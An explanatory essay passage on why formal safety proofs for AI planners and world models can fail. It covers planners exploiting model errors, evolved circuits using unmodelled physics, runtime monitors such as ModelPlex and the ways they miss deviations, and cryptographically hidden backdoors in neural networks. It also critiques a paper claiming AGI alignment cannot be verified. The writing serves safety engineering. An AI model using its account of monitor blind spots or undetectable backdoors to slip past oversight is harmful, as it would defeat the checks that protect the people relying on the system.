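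Murray's work also includes a mild example of an AI-written model with a limit that comes from its source material. Under Murray's direction, generative AI helped write the definitions and proofs using an existing library of rules for floating-point errors. Those rules describe the usual way of handling extremely small numbers, but some software replaces such numbers with zero. The machine-checked proof does not cover that software. A separate extension covers it but is not machine-checked. Murray audited the definitions and stated this limit.

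An AI may also be better than a human engineer at avoiding such omissions, because it has read the papers about attacks as well as the manuals. If asked what an instruction set architecture leaves out, a current AI could probably name caches, speculative execution and Rowhammer. This knowledge helps only with published effects, and only if the AI considers them when it writes the world model.

### Planners that find the model's errors

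As with the robot and the weak floor, a planner that searches for the best plan tends to find its model's errors. This happens even when the errors are random. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth exactly 50 points in reality. A world model estimates the value of each with an independent random error, equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 such errors is on average

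−5 + 10 × 100/101 ≈ 4.9,

so the planner expects about 54.9 points and gets 50. The model is not biased, yet its estimate for the chosen plan is almost always too high.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this in their survey as a known problem with learned world models: optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In the factory, the operators had kept the pump below 3 units, where the model was right. The planner ran it at 20 because a higher flow fills the tank faster and the model predicted no harm.

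Experiments with evolved circuits show that a search can exploit effects its designers did not consider. The search generates many circuits at random, tests them, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used this method to configure part of a programmable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Bird and Layzell recount in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit had none of the timing components an engineer would normally use. It relied on some subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, an unintended ability to store charge.

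Bird and Layzell describe a later experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Since a random circuit almost never oscillates, the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radios that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a high score. Circuits from an earlier experiment worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path for current. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby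 bench.

Nobody could fully explain how the successful oscillators worked. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate, so it must have left out or misjudged something that the real circuits used.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation could not have invented the radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions that its author puts in. Their search ran on real hardware and exploited real effects that were missing from the designers' picture of the circuit. A planner that searches inside a world model can instead exploit something that is true only in the model, such as a pressure line that no pump can affect. The plan to run pump A at 20 units had passed a test only inside the model, whereas the circuits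 had passed one on real hardware before anyone accepted them.

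## Protecting a proof against causes its model leaves out

A designer who suspects that a model is missing something, but doesn't know what, can turn it into an over-approximation, which gives a set of possible next states instead of one. Let step(x) be the set that the model allows after state x. The requirement is that

whenever the real system can go from x to y, y is in step(x).

A rule that holds in every state the model can reach then also holds in every state the real system can reach. The condition works for coarse descriptions too, such as one that records which room a robot is in and not its exact position. Dalrymple and colleagues call a model of this kind a sound abstraction. (Secrecy needs more care because it compares two runs, as the random-number function that returns a secret showed.)

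### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Where outcomes are random, the designer can replace a probability by a range. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey models that do this. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states, the actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. The robust version gives a set of possible probabilities, and the guarantee assumes the worst of them:

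guarantee for a plan = the lowest chance of success under any probabilities in the set.

Enlarging the set can lower this minimum but never raise it. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use the example of a robot in a corridor. Each move to the left or right succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the robot slips one cell the other way. Suppose that a plan needs two successful moves in a row:

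| Range for one move | Guarantee for the plan |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 42% |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 30% |
| 0 to 1 | 0% |

The guarantee in the last row is true in any corridor, but it is worthless.

Suppose an unmodelled steady wind blows to the right, so that moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. With the range of 0.65 to 0.85, the proof guarantees a 42 per cent chance of success, but a plan with two moves to the left succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. The range of 0.55 to 0.95 would have covered the wind's effect, even though the designer did not know about it. Widening the range can therefore protect against an unknown cause, but only if the cause changes a number already in the model and the range is wide enough.

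More data collected under the same conditions does not protect a proof against causes absent from those conditions. If a designer estimates the range from 100 moves, the statistical error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 moves it is less than 1. But if all the moves took place on calm days, the extra data only narrows the range around 0.75, so the effect of wind falls further outside it.

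Many causes do not act by changing a number in the model. In Suilen and colleagues' definition, the states and actions are fixed, and only the probabilities vary. If the states are the cells of the corridor, no range of probabilities can represent a robot falling through the floor. In the factory with the shared water main, letting the flow in pump A take any value would not connect it to the pressure in line B. If the designer instead let the pressure drop by up to 40 per cent at any time, the model would cover the real behaviour, but no plan would meet the 10 per cent limit, even with the pump off.

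Adding the cause to the model gives a better guarantee than widening the probability ranges. Suppose the robot has to move once to the right and once to the left. If each move's probability of success can vary separately from 0.55 to 0.95, both are 0.55 in the worst case, and the guarantee is 0.55 × 0.55, or 30 per cent. If the model instead includes a steady wind that can blow in either direction and produces the same range, a wind that hinders one move helps the other, and the guarantee rises to 0.95 × 0.55, or 52 per cent.

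Over-approximation also makes systems more cautious. To allow for anything moving at 10 metres per second, the household robot from the earlier example would need 2.1 metres instead of half a metre to stop safely, so it would hardly ever move in a small kitchen.

If a learned model came with an estimate of its error, the designer could widen the model by that amount. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data will stay the same or that the agent has explored every state. Neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps changing its behavior. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the agent acts and treating states it has rarely visited as uncertified. This would have kept the delivery robot out of the warehouse shortcut even if nobody knew about the forklifts.

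### Removing the cause

Engineers can also change the device so that an assumption becomes true or unnecessary. Flushing and partitioning the caches under seL4 is meant to stop one program from affecting another's timing. The quantum key protocol with an untrusted relay makes assumptions about the detectors unnecessary.

The factory could give line B a separate water main, which would make the model's assumption true, but someone would have to suspect the connection first. It could instead fit a limiter that holds pump A to 3 units of flow. This would work even if no one suspected the connection, because it keeps the pump in the range that the logs cover. It would also protect against a valve that begins to close at 5 units, or any other effect that appears only at high flows. However, the limiter would make tanks fill more slowly. If a flow of 1 unit delivers 1 cubic metre per minute, filling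 a 60-cubic-metre tank takes 20 minutes at a flow of 3 and 3 minutes at a flow of 20.

Limiting each variable does not guarantee that the system stays within conditions it has operated in before. Twenty on/off devices have more than a million combinations, of which the logs may contain only a few hundred. The surroundings can also change, for example if someone connects another line to the same main.

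A change made to protect a proof may also introduce new effects. In seL4, for example, flushing the caches opened a new timing channel, which the designers had to close by padding. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for provable hardware includes sensors that erase their secret keys when tampered with, so that an attacker can't use the keys to sign false readings. This protection depends on the sensor detecting the tampering, which may not involve opening the device. The DDRop attack, for example, used a circuit board to interfere with a server's memory without opening the processor.

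### Checking each step against the model

A runtime monitor is meant to detect when the physical system deviates from the model, without changing the model. ModelPlex, a method developed by Mitsch and Platzer, derives the monitor from the verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex as a way to transfer a safety proof from the model to the physical system.

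For example, a controller might manage a tank that holds 10 litres. At least every 2 seconds, it measures the level x and chooses a flow f between −1 litre per second, which drains the tank, and 1 litre per second. In the model, only the flow changes the level. It is easy to prove that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision, because the controller must choose a flow of at most (10 − x)/2.

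Suppose that the sensor reads x at one moment and x′ after t seconds. The monitor has to determine whether the model could have gone from x to x′ in that time. A theorem prover simplifies this question in advance, until only arithmetic on the measured values remains:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (10 − x)/2, and 0 ≤ t ≤ 2, and x′ = x + f × t, with x and x′ both at least 0.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a paper on a safety model for self-driving cars, describes a runtime check as finishing the proof for two measured states. If the system starts in a permitted state and every check succeeds, the safety proof covers each measured state, whatever software chose the flows.

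Suppose a tank contains 6 litres and the controller chooses an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds the level should be 7 litres, but the sensor reads 7.8 because a pipe the model leaves out is adding 0.4 litres per second. The check fails, and a fallback takes over and drains the tank at 1 litre per second. This is faster than the pipe fills it, so the level falls even though the model doesn't include the pipe.

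The same pipe is more dangerous when the tank holds 9 litres. The model permits a flow of 0.5, which should fill the tank exactly. With the pipe, 10.8 litres have entered by the next measurement, and the alarm comes after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex therefore includes a second check, made before each action, that allows for a deviation of up to d litres per second. The controller may choose f only if

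x + 2 × (f + d) ≤ 10.

With d = 0.4, the highest permitted flow at 9 litres is 0.1 litres per second, and the tank stays safe. The engineer has to choose d, and no monitor can keep the tank safe if the real deviation is too large. A burst pipe that adds 5 litres per second would fill an empty tank between two measurements.

Simplex, an older method, also switches to a trusted controller when something goes wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that ModelPlex's monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the physical behaviour as well as the controller's choices.

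### When a monitor can help

A monitor can detect a deviation only if it shows up in something the system measures, so a fall in line B's pressure will go undetected if the line has no gauge. These monitors also do little to protect secrets. A program that leaks a key through the cache changes none of the values in an ISA-level model, so every check passes. Even if a monitor detected the leak, no fallback could make the key secret again.

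The alarm must also come early enough for a response to work. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give incomplete information, notes that the model guarantees recovery if the fallback acts at the start of the violation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a response and a deadline for every monitored condition. Acting gradually can make a deadline easier to meet. If the factory's planner switches the pump straight to 20 units, the pressure in line B may collapse before anyone can respond. If it raises the flow one unit at a time, the drop reaches 8 per cent at 4 units, which exceeds the 6 per cent the model allows, so the monitor can stop the pump before the drop reaches 10 per cent.

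The fallback needs to be safe in the conditions that caused the alarm, but the proof of its safety uses a model that has just turned out to be wrong. Draining the tank works against any extra inflow below 1 litre per second, whatever its source. A car can usually brake as a fallback, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, and a doctor cannot withdraw a drug that a patient has already taken.

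The monitor should not fail for the same reason as the planner. In their survey of safe world models, Wang and colleagues warn that the two may share sensors, clocks or learned representations. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends a separate safety filter that receives the world model's predictions and their uncertainties, and uses its own assumptions to decide whether to allow an action.

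### Monitoring probabilities

If a model gives only probabilities, a single surprising event does not refute it. Kurečka and colleagues study monitors that gather evidence over time while limiting the risk of a false alarm. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. In the corridor, whenever the robot tries to move right, the monitor multiplies the score by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The highest probability of success in the model is 0.85, and at that value the average multiplier is

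0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

The score therefore does not tend to grow if the model is right. If the alarm goes off at a score of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the robot runs. In the wind, moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95, and the score typically reaches 100 after about 100 such moves. That is fast enough if slips are harmless, but too slow if one slip could kill someone.

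A monitor can miss even a large deviation if it tracks the wrong quantity. Suppose it records how often moves succeed but not their direction, and the robot moves left and right equally often. In the wind, the average success rate is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, exactly what the original model predicts. Kurečka and colleagues tested monitors in 925 cases across 23 simulated environments. Their new design usually raised the alarm sooner than earlier ones, and it missed far fewer deviations when given more information about the situation, though someone still has to choose that information.

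### Searching for omissions

Before relying on a model, developers can also look for missing causes by comparing its predictions with the real system's behavior. Revizor and TREVEX do this for processors. AI makes such searches easier, since an agent can suggest causes from published research and run experiments continuously. For example, an AI agent found the flaw in Lean's runtime while testing lean-zip. Delgrange suggests using the verifier to direct exploration towards situations where the safety margin is small. Concentrating on the plans that a planner rates most highly would also make sense, because those are the most likely to exploit an error.

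The number of possible experiments grows quickly. Suppose a factory has 200 devices, and each experiment takes one minute and measures everything:

| Devices changed together | Experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 19,900 | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | 2.5 years |

This allows only one new setting per device and covers only effects that appear within a minute and that some instrument records. Experiments on a real factory can also cause the accident they are meant to prevent, so they have to start with small changes.

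How reassuring a fruitless search is depends on how likely it was to find an omission. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that the model omits an important cause. If the search would find such a cause 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

If it would find the cause only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

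One way to estimate how well a search finds omissions is to test it on known ones. ALVIE, for example, rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches in Sancus. Such a test may overstate how well a search finds unknown omissions, because people tend to discover the easier ones first. Finding an unknown omission may also require an action that the search doesn't include, as was the case for the mismatch ALVIE missed.

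A long test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. To rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure, and the result would apply only to similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that someone could plant a backdoor in a neural network that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find it.

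### Putting a number on the remaining doubt

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk assumes the argument behind it is sound. To get the full risk, one has to add the case in which it is not:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits an important cause, and the chance of harm in that case is 1 per cent. The total is

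0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the proved limit. Changing each number in turn shows where further work would help:

| Proved limit | Chance of an omitted cause | Chance of harm in that case | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
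| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 50% | 1 in 200 |

Making the proved limit a thousand times stricter hardly changes the total. A better search for omissions reduces the second number, and a monitor with a good fallback reduces the third. The last row shows what could happen if a planner tends to choose plans for which the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues break down the chance that an argument is sound into three factors:

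P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Machine-checked proofs improve only the last factor. If the factors are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.95, the argument has about a 6 per cent chance of being unsound. Using a proof checker to raise the last factor to 0.9999 reduces that chance to 1.1 per cent, nearly all of which comes from doubt about the model.

Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values for these probabilities are unlikely to be available, but argue that crude ones are enough to show when a tiny calculated risk should not be taken at face value. As a rough guide, they cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That suggests how often experts make serious mistakes, but it is of little use in judging a particular world model.

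Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, an unsound argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. They also explain that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is one in ten thousand. But two models based on the same manual or the same logs are not independent, since they probably omit the same causes.

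### An argument that permanent certification is impossible

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no method can permanently certify that a general AI is safe, where "general" means that the AI can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. The argument builds on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

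Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update will preserve its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that a system can have a permanent certificate only once its behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and a particular program can still have a proof. Call a program safe if it answers every input and never answers 100, and let each update add 1 to all its answers. The update makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 99, and the theorem applies. But a program that always answers 101 will answer 102 after one update, then 103. Its behaviour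 never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every future version is safe.

Another theorem concerns what Gumbau Mezquita calls bounded verification schemes, which check a system's behaviour on only a finite set of inputs at each stage. Such a scheme is "faithful" if it approves the system whenever all the behaviour it checks is correct. For any faithful scheme, one can construct a system that behaves safely on exactly the inputs the scheme will check and unsafely on all others. The scheme approves every version of this system, though all of them are unsafe.

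The point about testing is sound, but the definition excludes verifiers that read the program. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries do. The construction also requires the designer to know the test inputs in advance. A single unpredictable test would almost certainly expose this system, but it might miss one that misbehaved on only a few inputs.

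Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another does not help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be a general, self-modifying AI that needed its own supervisor. A proof checker is a counterexample when the supervised system can supply a proof, because the checker does not need to modify itself. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, however hard it was to find.

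The theorems therefore do not rule out a system that may update itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and its drawback, that some safe changes will be too hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a limit of this kind in its title. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified in principle, although the computation may take far too long in the worst case.

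The impossibility results are about programs as mathematical objects, which run exactly as written. An algorithm that could answer every question about programs would still not detect that two pipes in a factory share a water main.
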